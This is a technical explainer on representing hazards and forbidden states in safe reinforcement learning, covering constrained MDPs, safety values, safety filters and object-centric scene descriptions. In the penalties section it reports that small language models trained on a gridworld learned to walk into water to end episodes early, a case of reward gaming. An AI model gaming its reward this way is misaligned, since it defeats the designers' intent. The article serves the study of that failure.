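# Representing hazards and forbidden states for learned agents

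## What is a forbidden state, and what does an agent know about the state it is in?

A learned agent is a robot or computer program that chooses its own actions and has learned to do so from data or trial and error. Most such agents have places they should stay out of and conditions they should not bring about. For example, a delivery robot should keep off the stairs, and a self-driving car should not mount the pavement. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to build these limits into the agent's training or into a component that supervises it. They have to write each limit in a form a machine can check and make sure the agent can tell from its sensor data when it is about to cross that limit.

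The usual mathematical framework is still the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, before today's agents existed. Small test worlds for learned agents followed in 2017, and researchers still use one of them, a grid with lava.

### A grid with lava

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of small grids in which an agent occupies one cell and moves one cell at a time. The grid below is a simplified lava grid in the same style. A marks the agent's starting cell, G the goal and L lava.

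```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  L  .  .
.  .  L  .  .
A  .  L  .  G
```

The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. In this grid, it consists of which cell the agent occupies and which cells hold lava. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *dynamics* are the rule for how a state and an action lead to the next state; here, a move shifts the agent by one cell unless a wall stops it. After each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Leike and colleagues gave +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, so longer routes to the goal earn less in total. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action, and it may involve chance.

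In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many *episodes*, each running from the start to the goal or to a time limit, and adjusts its policy to raise its expected total reward. States, actions, dynamics and reward together form a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there.

Suppose lava scorches the robot but does not stop it. The straight route takes four moves, passes through one lava cell and earns 50 − 4 = 46. The route through the gap at the top takes ten moves and earns 40. The reward does not depend on lava, so training will teach the robot to take the straight route.

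### State, observation and representation

An agent seldom has access to the state itself. Its sensors give it an *observation*, which it turns into a *representation* and uses to choose actions. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write these steps as functions. An observation function O maps the state s to an observation o. A representation function φ maps that observation, or several recent ones, to a representation x. The policy picks an action from x alone.

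Information can be lost at either stage. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent moves through grids from the 2017 suite and observes only the coordinates of its own cell, which is enough as long as the obstacles don't move. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used a 5 × 5 lava grid in two settings, with the same kind of underlying state but different views. In one, the agent saw the whole map. In the other, it started with part of the map and uncovered the rest through a 3 × 3 window, so it had to start moving before it knew the full layout.

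The same observation can also be represented in different ways. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show one moment in a gridworld as a table of integers, a block of text characters and a coloured picture. All three contain the same facts, but a given agent may find it harder to work out its column from one of them than from the others.

If two states end up with the same representation, the policy picks each action with the same probability in both:

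$$\phi(O(s_1)) = \phi(O(s_2)) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s_1) = \pi(a \mid s_2) \text{ for every action } a$$

If an agent observes only its own coordinates and the lava column is missing from half of the episodes, the agent cannot tell whether it is safe to move right from the cell to the left of that column. It can always move right and enter lava in half of its episodes, or always go around and waste six steps in the half without lava. More training will not teach it to move right only when the way is clear, because its observation in that cell is the same in both cases. Memory helps only if an earlier observation differed between the two cases.

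Grouping states is sometimes necessary. The small grid in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) allows 2 × 10²⁵ arrangements of lava. An agent cannot practise on all of them, so it has to apply what it learned on some to the rest, which means treating them as alike in some respect. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) call a representation that gives every distinct state its own label a ground representation, and one that may give several states the same label a state abstraction. In one of their examples, an abstraction merges states 2a and 2b, although the same action leads from 2a to state 3 and from 2b to state 4. Predicting where the action leads from the merged state requires knowing the previous action, so the merged description has lost the Markov property. If state 4 contained lava,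 an agent that knew only the merged state could not tell whether the action was safe, but it could if its description distinguished 2a from 2b.

Echchahed and Castro add that too much information slows learning down, while too little rules out the best policy. A designer therefore wants the coarsest description that still separates dangerous states from safe ones, but it is hard to know in advance which details matter. A driving agent, for example, needs to know the colour of a traffic light but not the colour of a building.

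### Failure, prohibition and hazard

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as the robot standing in lava. We can mark it with a margin function h(s) that is negative inside the set and zero or positive outside. Leike and colleagues gave the agent a similar number in another of their grids, an island surrounded by water, where it receives its distance in steps from the nearest water cell. For the lava grid, we can subtract one half from the distance to the nearest lava, which gives −0.5 in the lava, 0.5 beside it and 1.5 at the starting cell. Many papers use the opposite sign. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, values of h at or below zero are safe.

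A *forbidden state* is one that a designer or user has ruled out, whether or not physical harm follows. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car on the pavement or in the opposite lane, where it may damage nothing but exposes other people to more risk. In the lava grid, the owner might forbid the robot to cross a white rug. A state can also belong to the failure set without being forbidden, such as being in a pool of acid that the designer forgot to list. Grbic and Risi call the states to avoid "unsafe", but that word is better kept for the wider set of states from which failure has become unavoidable, such as sliding on ice towards lava.

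A *hazard* is an object, place, condition or action that can lead to failure. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, penalizes the agent in some tasks for entering marked areas, touching pillars or displacing fragile vases, and in others for exceeding a speed limit. A map of dangerous locations cannot express a speed limit, and a representation that omits velocity does not distinguish a robot driving slowly from one driving too fast.

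### Penalty, cost limit and ban

The simplest way to attach a prohibition is a penalty in the reward. If the agent loses 5 for each lava cell it enters, the straight route through the grid earns 50 − 4 − 5 = 41, and the detour earns 40. The agent still walks through the lava, because the six steps it saves are worth 6, more than the penalty. A penalty of 7 reduces the straight route's reward to 39, so the agent takes the detour. But that penalty suits only this layout. If the grid gains a row and the lava column gains a cell, the detour takes twelve moves and earns 38, so the agent crosses the lava again for 39.

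A designer can set the penalty very high, but the agent may then be too cautious to do its job. Grbic and Risi trained a second network to override the main policy near danger, and they had to search for a setting that punished collisions but still let the robot reach its goal.

Penalties can also interact with the rest of the reward in unintended ways. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train small language models on the island grid, where entering the water ends the episode. Each step reduces the reward by 1, so entering the water early scored better than wandering for a long time, and the models learned to head for the water. The researchers think the models mistook the water for the goal, since both end the episode. Models of up to 7 billion parameters failed in this way. At 14 billion, one training run reached the goal but others did not, so it is doubtful that increasing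 model size alone would fix the problem.

A second method keeps the harm in a separate account. Each step carries a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, here 1 for entering lava and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit κ on the expected total. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \kappa$$

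E with subscript π is the average over the episodes that policy π produces, and T is the last step of an episode. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit of this form, with plain sums over an episode of fixed length.

The designer no longer has to guess how much lost time is as bad as entering the lava. But an agent that maximises reward will enter the lava as often as the limit allows. With κ = 0.1, the best policy in the grid takes the straight route in one episode out of ten and the detour in the other nine. It earns 0.1 × 46 + 0.9 × 40 = 40.6 on average and meets the limit exactly. If it chooses independently each time, the chance that it burns at least once in ten episodes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general objection that the constraint applies to an aggregate, so individual runs can break the rule even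 when the policy is optimal.

The average also conceals how the visits bunch together. One visit in each of ten episodes out of a hundred comes to 0.1 per episode, and so do ten visits in a single episode out of a hundred. The chance of entering lava at all is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove how the two quantities relate. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so, writing F for the set of lava states,

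$$\Pr(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) \;\le\; \sum_{t} \Pr(s_t \in F) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of visits to } F]$$

A limit of 0.1 expected lava visits per episode therefore guarantees that the agent enters lava in at most one episode in ten. A policy can meet that one-in-ten bound and still exceed the limit. For example, a policy that enters lava twenty times in one episode out of a hundred, and never in the others, averages 0.2 visits per episode.

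Many versions of the framework also discount costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a lava visit at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a visit, so a limit of "0.1 visits per episode" can allow more than 0.1 visits per episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the resulting error when the limit is on the probability of ever being unsafe, and shows that a suitably tighter cost limit removes that error.

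The third method is a ban, which requires h(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t. Wachi and colleagues write the strict form as a requirement that this hold with probability one. In the lava grid, the agent then takes the detour however large the reward at the goal.

When the dynamics involve chance, a strict ban can rule out a trip that carries only a small risk. Suppose each move has a one in a hundred chance of going in a random direction instead. The gap lies directly above a lava cell, so a robot that crosses it will fall in on about one trip in 400. A cost limit of 0.1 allows the trip, but the strict ban keeps the robot on the left side permanently. Wachi and colleagues advise choosing the formulation by the level of safety the problem demands. A cost limit is suitable for a scorched casing that is cheap to repair, while an injury to a bystander calls for something much closer to a ban.

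Both kinds of limit can apply to one cost at once. *MDPO* (2026) does this for a robot hand, and turns the per-step limit into a limit on a running total by adding only increases over the highest cost so far. If the costs in an episode are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the amounts added are 0.2, 0.3 and 0, which total 0.5, the highest cost of any single step.

A ban also causes a problem during learning, because an agent that learns only from experience finds out about lava by walking into it. On the island grid, Leike and colleagues gave their agents the distance to the water at every step. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training, because neither learning algorithm could treat that distance as a constraint.

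### Three tests of generalisation

An agent that stays out of the lava in its training grid may have learned to avoid lava, or it may have learned a sequence of ten moves. A tester has to change the grid to find out which. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures generalisation by the *generalisation gap*, which is performance in the training environments minus performance in separate test environments. A gap of zero doesn't show that the agent is safe, because an agent that enters lava equally often in training and testing can also have a gap of zero. The gap also depends on what the tester changed.

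A *new layout* puts familiar objects in new positions, as when the gap in the lava column moves from the top row to the bottom. Leike and colleagues shifted the passage through their lava by one cell. Their two agents, trained with the algorithms Rainbow and A2C for a million steps, scored an average of −72.5 and −78.5 per episode in the changed grid. In some cases the agent ran straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Both agents received the whole grid as a matrix of numbers, which included the lava's new position, but training on a single layout had not required them to use that information.

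Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models from 2025 the same problem as text, without training them on it or explaining the rules. Average scores ranged from −54.7 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to −6.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, where about 40 was attainable. The lack of instructions cannot fully explain the low scores, because the same models came close to the maximum on the island grid with equally little guidance. GPT-5-mini correctly identified the letter L as lava, but in one failed episode it misjudged its position as lined up with the gap and moved up from a cell directly beneath lava.

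A *new instance* is a different example of a familiar kind, such as blue lava for an agent that has only encountered red. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* uses lava in three colours (94% red, 5% blue and 1% purple), so an agent can train for a long time before it encounters purple. Whether the colour matters depends on how the grid is represented. An agent that receives the grid as letters, with L for every kind of lava, can't distinguish blue lava from red. To an agent that receives pixels, blue lava may look like a different substance.

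*Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) reports the same kind of test on real objects, using policies that bring a robot into position beside an object. A policy trained on one suitcase scored 0.91 and 0.96 on two measures of alignment with suitcases it had never seen. For drawer organisers, the scores were 0.60 and 0.73. Each category had its own policy, so these scores don't measure how well a policy handles unfamiliar kinds of object.

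A tester must make sure that a new instance does not introduce other changes. The robot tests in *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) vary appearance, background, geometry or layout one at a time, with the camera and the robot's base fixed. Geometry is not varied for a battery-insertion task, because different dimensions would alter its mechanics. Blue lava that also spreads from cell to cell would present the same problem, since it changes the dynamics as well as the colour.

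A *new category* is a kind of object that was absent from training, such as an open shaft in the floor when the training grids contained only lava. An agent that avoids lava of any colour in any position can still walk into the shaft. To avoid the shaft, it needs a representation of something lava and shafts have in common, such as the fact that a robot can't enter either one and come out undamaged.

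## Does danger begin at the harm or before it?

A robot is driving down a narrow corridor towards a wall 1.5 m away. Its brakes can slow it at up to 1 m/s². A vehicle moving at speed v with maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 2 m/s the robot needs 2 m, so it will hit the wall whatever it does. At 1 m/s it needs only 0.5 m, so it can stop with a metre to spare.

At 8.5 m the robot has not hit the wall yet, so it is outside the failure set at either speed, and its margin h, here the distance to the wall, is 1.5 m in both cases. The *unsafe set* is larger. It contains every state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, including the failure states themselves. Control engineers often call it the *backward reachable tube* of the failure set. In the corridor, a robot at position x is in the unsafe set when

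$$10 - x < \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If the robot can instead brake at 2 m/s², it needs only 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it is safe. The failure set has not changed, but the unsafe set has shrunk. At the 8.5 m mark, unsafe speeds now begin at 2.45 m/s instead of 1.73 m/s.

A robot's position is enough to tell whether it has crashed, but to tell whether a crash has become unavoidable, the agent also has to represent the robot's speed. The agent can leave out braking power if it never changes, but if the robot sometimes carries heavy loads, the state has to include braking power too.

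Steering has the same effect as braking. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the safe states of a simulated car on a race track and finds that they lie farther from the edges of the track as the car goes faster. The main result of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) is that constraints learned from safe demonstrations approximate the unsafe set. The paper also compares two simulated cars near the same round obstacle. The car with the bigger unsafe set had limits on its speed and steering commands about half as large as the other's.

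### The safety value

The *safety value* V(s) is the smallest margin h reached from state s under the best avoiding behaviour. With the weaker brakes, the robot at 2 m/s would need another half metre of corridor to stop, so V = −0.5, while at 1 m/s, V = 1. With the stronger brakes, V = 0.5 at 2 m/s. A negative V marks the unsafe set, just as a negative h marks the failure set.

Most problems have no simple formula like the stopping distance, but V always satisfies an equation that relates each state to the states that can follow it:

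$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. V(f(s, a)) is the smallest margin the agent will have from then on if it acts as well as possible, and the maximum selects the action with the highest such value. The minimum takes the smaller of that value and the present margin, because later safety can't undo a harm that is happening now. Without the minimum, a robot in lava would count as safe if it could drive out.

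The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a corridor made of cells. The state consists of the number of free cells d between the robot and the wall, and the robot's speed v, which is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step the robot moves v cells and then raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it. The margin h is d, and a negative d measures how far the robot would have run past the wall. We start by guessing that V equals h everywhere, put that guess into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the result. For a robot two cells from the wall, this gives:

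| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess, V = h | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After one pass | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After two passes | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| After three passes | 2 | 1 | −1 |

At speed 2 the robot will be right in front of the wall after one step, whatever it does, so the first pass lowers its value to 0. It will still be moving at a speed of at least 1, which takes it one cell too far, so the second pass lowers the value to −1. The third pass changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. Each pass accounts for one more step. If the robot could slow down by two units in one step, it would stop just in time, and its value at speed 2 would be 0.

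The same method works on a grid of states for real vehicles, but the grid soon becomes too large as state variables are added. Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points for a race car with five state variables. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six. Beyond that, researchers usually train a neural network to approximate V, and some of these networks take camera images as input.

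Training a network on the equation above runs into a difficulty, because the equation also has wrong solutions. If the lowest margin anywhere is −3, then setting V to −5 in every state satisfies it perfectly. Starting from h, as in the table, avoids this, but a network starts from arbitrary values. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the usual remedy to work by Jaime Fisac and colleagues in 2019, who added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In a world without chance, the discounted equation is

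$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\left\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

This version has only one solution, but it gives extra weight to the present margin, so danger further ahead counts for less. With γ = 0.7, the doomed robot two cells from the wall at speed 2 has a value of 0.11, so it looks safe. With γ = 0.9995, the setting Wang and colleagues used for their race car, its value is −0.998, which marks it as unsafe. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls the discounted value a good approximation of the exact one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states exact, and reports close agreement with grid solutions in numerical experiments.

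### How a safety filter uses the value

A *safety filter* checks each action that the agent's ordinary policy proposes and substitutes a safer one when needed. With V and the dynamics f available, the rule is short:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(f(s,a_{\text{task}})) \ge \delta \\ \arg\max_{a'} V(f(s,a')) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here a_task is the action the policy proposes, and δ is a margin that the designer sets at zero or above. Suppose the robot in the corridor of cells is three cells from the wall at speed 1, and its policy proposes to speed up. Speeding up would put it two cells from the wall at speed 2, where V is −1, so the filter brakes instead. A filter that checked h would accept the proposal, because two free cells would remain.

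If V and f are exact and the robot starts in a safe state, δ can be zero. In practice the filter needs some slack. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists conditions for safe intervention, including up-to-date state estimates and enough lead time for sensing and switching delays. At 8.5 m and 2 m/s, the robot with the stronger brakes has half a metre to spare. If the filter takes 0.3 seconds to react, the robot covers 0.6 m before it starts braking, so it hits the wall.

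*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that any fallback policy will do, even if it is not the best one, provided the filter can predict correctly whether the policy will keep the agent safe. A weak fallback only makes the filter step in more often. At 1.5 m/s, full braking at 1 m/s² stops the robot in about 1.1 m, while a gentle fallback at 0.5 m/s² needs 2.25 m, so the filter has to act more than a metre earlier.

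An error in V is more serious when it makes the filter treat an unsafe state as safe, because the agent may crash. With the opposite error, the agent loses only some time or freedom. Wang and colleagues counted both kinds of error on their race track, using the grid solution as the correct answer. One hand-derived formula that ignored the car's limits on acceleration and turning had a false-safe rate of 25.5%, and a filter based on it prevented collisions in only 68 of 100 trials.

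A value that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did much better, and its accuracy depended on the inputs. The false-safe rate was 1.45% when the inputs were the car's map coordinates, but fell to 0.22% when they were measurements relative to the track, such as the distance to the edge and the curvature ahead. This is probably because the network no longer had to learn the shape of the track before it could work out how close the edge was. They made this comparison on a single track, so we can't tell from it how either version would do on a new one.

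### A label, a margin or a number of steps

A designer can also feed information about nearby danger into the agent's policy, so that the agent learns to take it into account. The simplest form is a yes/no label. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses one for simulated motorway driving. When the car comes within a distance of 0.2 of another vehicle, the recording stops and the whole drive gets the label 1. All other drives get 0. These labels are easy to collect, but they don't show which actions led to the violation. Even a correct yes/no label for every state wouldn't show how dangerous that state is. In the corridor of cells, a robot three cells from the wall is safe both at speed 0 and at speed 2, but at speed 2 it has to start braking at once.

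The safety value separates those two states, with V = 3 for the first and V = 0 for the second. It does not indicate how soon the harm will come, so a value of −1 could mean a crash in two steps or in two hundred. It also holds only if the agent behaves as well as possible from now on, which an agent still in training can't do.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, instead used the number of steps to the next violation. At the end of each episode, their method labels every state the agent visited with the number of steps from there to the next violation. If no violation followed, the label is a fixed maximum, the *safety horizon*. A network, which they call the *steps-to-cost* model, learns from these labels to output a probability for each number of steps. For example, if an agent has passed through a state ten times, crashed two steps later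 three times and did not crash the other seven, the network should give about 0.3 to "two steps" and 0.7 to the maximum. They set the horizon at 40 or 80 steps, depending on the task, and grouped the steps in fours, so the policy receives 10 or 20 numbers in addition to its usual observation.

The steps-to-cost model's probabilities reflect the agent's recent experience, while V describes what the best behaviour could achieve. If the agent has often crashed from a state where a careful driver could have stopped, V is positive there but the model predicts a crash. The model therefore can't identify the unsafe set, although its predictions may be more useful than V to an agent that still drives badly.

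Mani and colleagues first tested whether such information would help by giving an agent the true distance to the water in four versions of the island grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent that saw only a picture of the grid learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near its starting point. It avoided the water but did not reach the goal consistently. With the distance as an extra input, the same algorithm learned to reach the goal.

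They then trained steps-to-cost models from scratch alongside the policies in four harder simulated tasks. A robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, a car had to drive through traffic, and a simple point-shaped robot had to reach a goal (PointGoal1) or press buttons in the right order (PointButton1) while avoiding hazards. The table shows averages over five training runs for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), one of the algorithms they tested.

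| Task | Performance: CPO alone | Performance: with steps-to-cost | Violations: CPO alone | Violations: with steps-to-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 4154 | 7176 | 6667 drops | 4797 drops |
| Driving | 9% success | 47% success | total cost 2715 | total cost 1997 |
| PointGoal1 | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 per 100 steps |
| PointButton1 | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 per 100 steps |

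Performance improved more than safety did. Violations fell by more than a quarter in the first two tasks but by only about 7% in the last two. The other three on-policy algorithms also improved on both measures, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With TRPO-PID, for instance, the success rate in driving rose from 8% to 12%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

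Mani and colleagues also tried two other representations. A single number, the expected risk of a violation under the current policy, did not improve on CPO, which already estimates something similar internally. A steps-to-cost model that learned only from the current policy's episodes helped, but less than one that also used earlier episodes. In this experiment, a distribution therefore worked better than that particular number, but the results don't show how it compares with V, which measures something else.

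The representation transferred to another task, with some loss. The researchers trained a steps-to-cost model on PointButton1, then used it without further training for a new policy on PointGoal1. The new policy learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than one trained with plain CPO. By the end of training, however, a model trained from scratch on PointGoal1 gave better results, which Mani and colleagues attribute to the different distribution of costly states in the two tasks. When they let the transferred model continue learning, it caught up and met the limit sooner than the one trained from scratch. Both tasks used the same robot and the same observation format, which the researchers had changed to make the transfer possible, so the test doesn't show whether the model would work for a robot with different brakes.

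The fixed horizon also limits what the model can represent. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the entrance can no longer avoid failure, but the model assigns the entrance a low risk because the failure is so many steps away. An exact safety value would be negative at the entrance, however long the track is.

### Learned recovery zones

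Researchers combined learned estimates of future danger with a fallback policy well before steps-to-cost models appeared. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after a given action. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a second policy, trained only to reduce the risk, takes over. The state-action pairs above the threshold form the *recovery set*. This set resembles the unsafe set with some margin around it, but it depends on how well the agent currently behaves as well as on what is possible.

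The critic and the recovery policy first learned from recorded violations, which the researchers produced deliberately, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than with the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher with a surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They ran each method only three times on the arm. In the one task where they removed parts of the method, performance fell sharply without the recorded violations. In most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak to prevent the harm.

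Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy and the filter together with a model of the dynamics that estimates its own uncertainty. The filter keeps the agent away from failures and from regions where the model's predictions are uncertain because the agent has little experience there. The permitted region grows as the agent collects data. Eisele and colleagues report about a hundred times fewer failures than established methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking on two legs.

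### What happens when the robot changes

A wall at the 10 m mark is in the same place for every robot, so a designer can specify the failure set once and reuse it. Each robot must then compute which states lead to the wall. The unsafe set already includes those states, so a filter only has to check whether the next state is in it, but that set is valid only for the dynamics used to compute it. Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning and the unsafe set to a value function. A value function makes it easier to choose an action but is harder to transfer to a new problem.

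A robot that uses another robot's unsafe set can be too cautious or not cautious enough. If the robot with strong brakes uses the set computed for weak ones, it will slow to 1.73 m/s at the 8.5 m mark, although 2.45 m/s would be safe. Qadri and colleagues show that a more agile robot is generally too cautious when it has to respect a less agile one's unsafe set. If the robot with weak brakes uses a filter with values for strong brakes, the filter lets it pass the 8.5 m mark at 2 m/s, and the robot hits the wall. Training a new policy with the robot's actual brakes would avoid that crash, because the policy could learn to slow down earlier.

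The dynamics can also change while a robot is in use. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) notes that values computed on a grid and values learned by a network both adapt poorly to such changes. *LBA-CBF* (2026) gives an unknown load, a gust of wind and a change in tyre grip as examples, and proposes a filter that keeps several candidate models of the dynamics. At every step, the filter compares how well each model has predicted the most recent movements. After a sudden change, however, the comparison includes observations from before the change until enough new ones replace them, so the filter may still use a model with the wrong stopping distance during that time.

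## How does the description of a scene decide what carries over to new objects and layouts?

In the corridor, one number described the robot's surroundings, the distance to the wall. A room with several vases needs a longer description, and a designer can put the same facts into quite different forms. The choice of form matters mainly when someone adds a vase or moves the furniture after training, because the policy then receives a description it has never received before.

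### One room, five descriptions

Suppose a robot stands at (1, 1) on a floor plan marked in metres, with vases at (3, 1), (1, 3.5) and (4, 5). A ceiling camera gives a *raw image*, a grid of coloured pixels. A *fixed-length vector* describes the room with eight numbers in a set order: the robot's two coordinates, then those of vases 1, 2 and 3.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks introduced in Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offers distance readings grouped by object type. A simulated lidar divides the robot's surroundings into equal sectors and gives a separate ring of readings for each type of object. The documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, the suite's successor, lists 16 readings for the goal, each between 0 and 1, with a maximum distance of 3. A reading near 1 means that an object of that type is close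 in that direction. Real lidar uses a laser to measure distances and doesn't identify objects, so the simulator supplies the types.

What the agent observes and what it is penalised for are separate settings. A sample configuration on Ecosyste.ms, which hosts a copy of Safety Gym's instructions, has one switch for observing hazard areas, another for observing vases and a third for penalising entry into hazard areas. A designer could therefore penalise the agent for entering areas it can't observe. Conversely, the first level of Safety-Gymnasium's goal task includes one vase that the agent can observe but that carries no penalty.

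A *list of objects* has one entry for each object. In *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang, 2021), each entry has a "where" (the position) and a "what" (an identifier), and the robot arm's entry has the same format as those of the things it handles. A *graph* adds links between pairs of objects, which can record facts such as the distance between two vases. *Object slots* are vectors that serve the same purpose as list entries, but a neural network learns from images what to put in them. Descriptions like these, with a separate part for each object, are *object-centric*.

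The table shows how four changes affect each description. "Shift" means that the robot and the vases all move by the same amount.

| Description | Reorder the vases | Add a vase | Shift the whole scene | Repaint the vases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | No order to change | Same size, new pixels | Objects land on other pixels | Pixels change |
| Fixed-length vector | Numbers swap places | No place for it | All coordinates change | No change |
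| Lidar by type | No order to change | Same number of readings | No change | No change |
| List or graph | Same set of entries | One more entry | Depends on the coordinates | Only the colour changes, if listed |
| Learned slots | No fixed order | Needs a spare slot | Usually changes | May change unpredictably |

A description that stays the same when the scene changes is an advantage only if the change is irrelevant. If the red vases are antiques and the blue ones are plastic, both the vector and the lidar leave out the color that distinguishes them.

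### A fourth vase

Suppose the owner of the vases tells the robot to stay at least 1 m from each of them. If dᵢ(s) is the distance from the robot to vase i in state s, the rule has the margin

$$h(s) = \min_i \left(d_i(s) - 1\right)$$

Here a negative h marks a forbidden state, although the vase may still be intact. The three vases are 2 m, 2.5 m and 5 m away, so h = 1. We then add a fourth vase at (1, 0.2), 0.8 m from the robot. If the scene is described as a list of objects, the rule includes one more distance and gives h = −0.2. Taking a minimum works for any number of vases in any order, except that an empty room needs a convention, such as a very large h.

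The fixed-length vector has no place for the fourth vase. A program that fills in only the first three still computes h = 1, so a safety filter would leave the robot where it is. Reserving more places only postpones the problem, and the empty places must hold some value. If they hold zeros, the rule treats each empty place as a vase at the corner of the room.

The lidar passes this test too. If a reading falls linearly from 1 at the robot to 0 at 3 m away, a vase 1 m away gives 2/3, so the rule becomes "keep every vase reading at or below 2/3". The new vase gives 0.73, which violates the rule. When two vases lie in the same direction, the ring describes only the nearer one, which is enough for this rule. But the readings can't support a rule about the number of vases, or about the gap between two vases when one is behind the other.

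The rule works for a fourth vase because its author wrote it for any number of vases. A learned policy may not carry over as easily. In a plain neural network (a *multilayer perceptron*), each place in the input vector has its own weights, so what the network learned about place 1 does not automatically apply to place 4. A *transformer* applies the same weights to every entry and uses attention to let the entries influence each other. Unless it is given their order, it treats them as a set of any size.

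Before the current systems, researchers had some success with scenes containing more objects than in training. *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a grid game in which a hunter receives a reward of 1 for each cow it catches or zombie it kills, and 5 for dealing with them all. If a zombie catches the hunter, the episode ends with a penalty of 1. The method finds objects in the image, sorts them into categories by appearance and processes each category with its own small network. When tested with four cows and four zombies, agents trained with one of each did slightly better than agents of the same design trained with four of each from the start. Three other methods made no significant progress on the test.

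Yi and colleagues also trained agents on grids with either four cows or four zombies, and their method again coped with grids that had both. When they switched off the zombie network in an agent trained on the full game, its average return on a grid with only zombies fell from 8.27 to 1.17. On a grid with only cows, it hardly changed (8.29 and 8.13). The agent had evidently stored what it learned about zombies in that network, which it could apply to each new zombie. The returns combine hunting with survival, so they don't show how often a zombie caught the agent.

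### A glass bowl

Now the owner puts a glass bowl on the floor, half a metre from the robot. The bowl is as fragile as the vases, but it does not affect h because the rule takes its minimum only over vases. The bowl belongs to a new category, and a description that works for any number of vases may not help with it.

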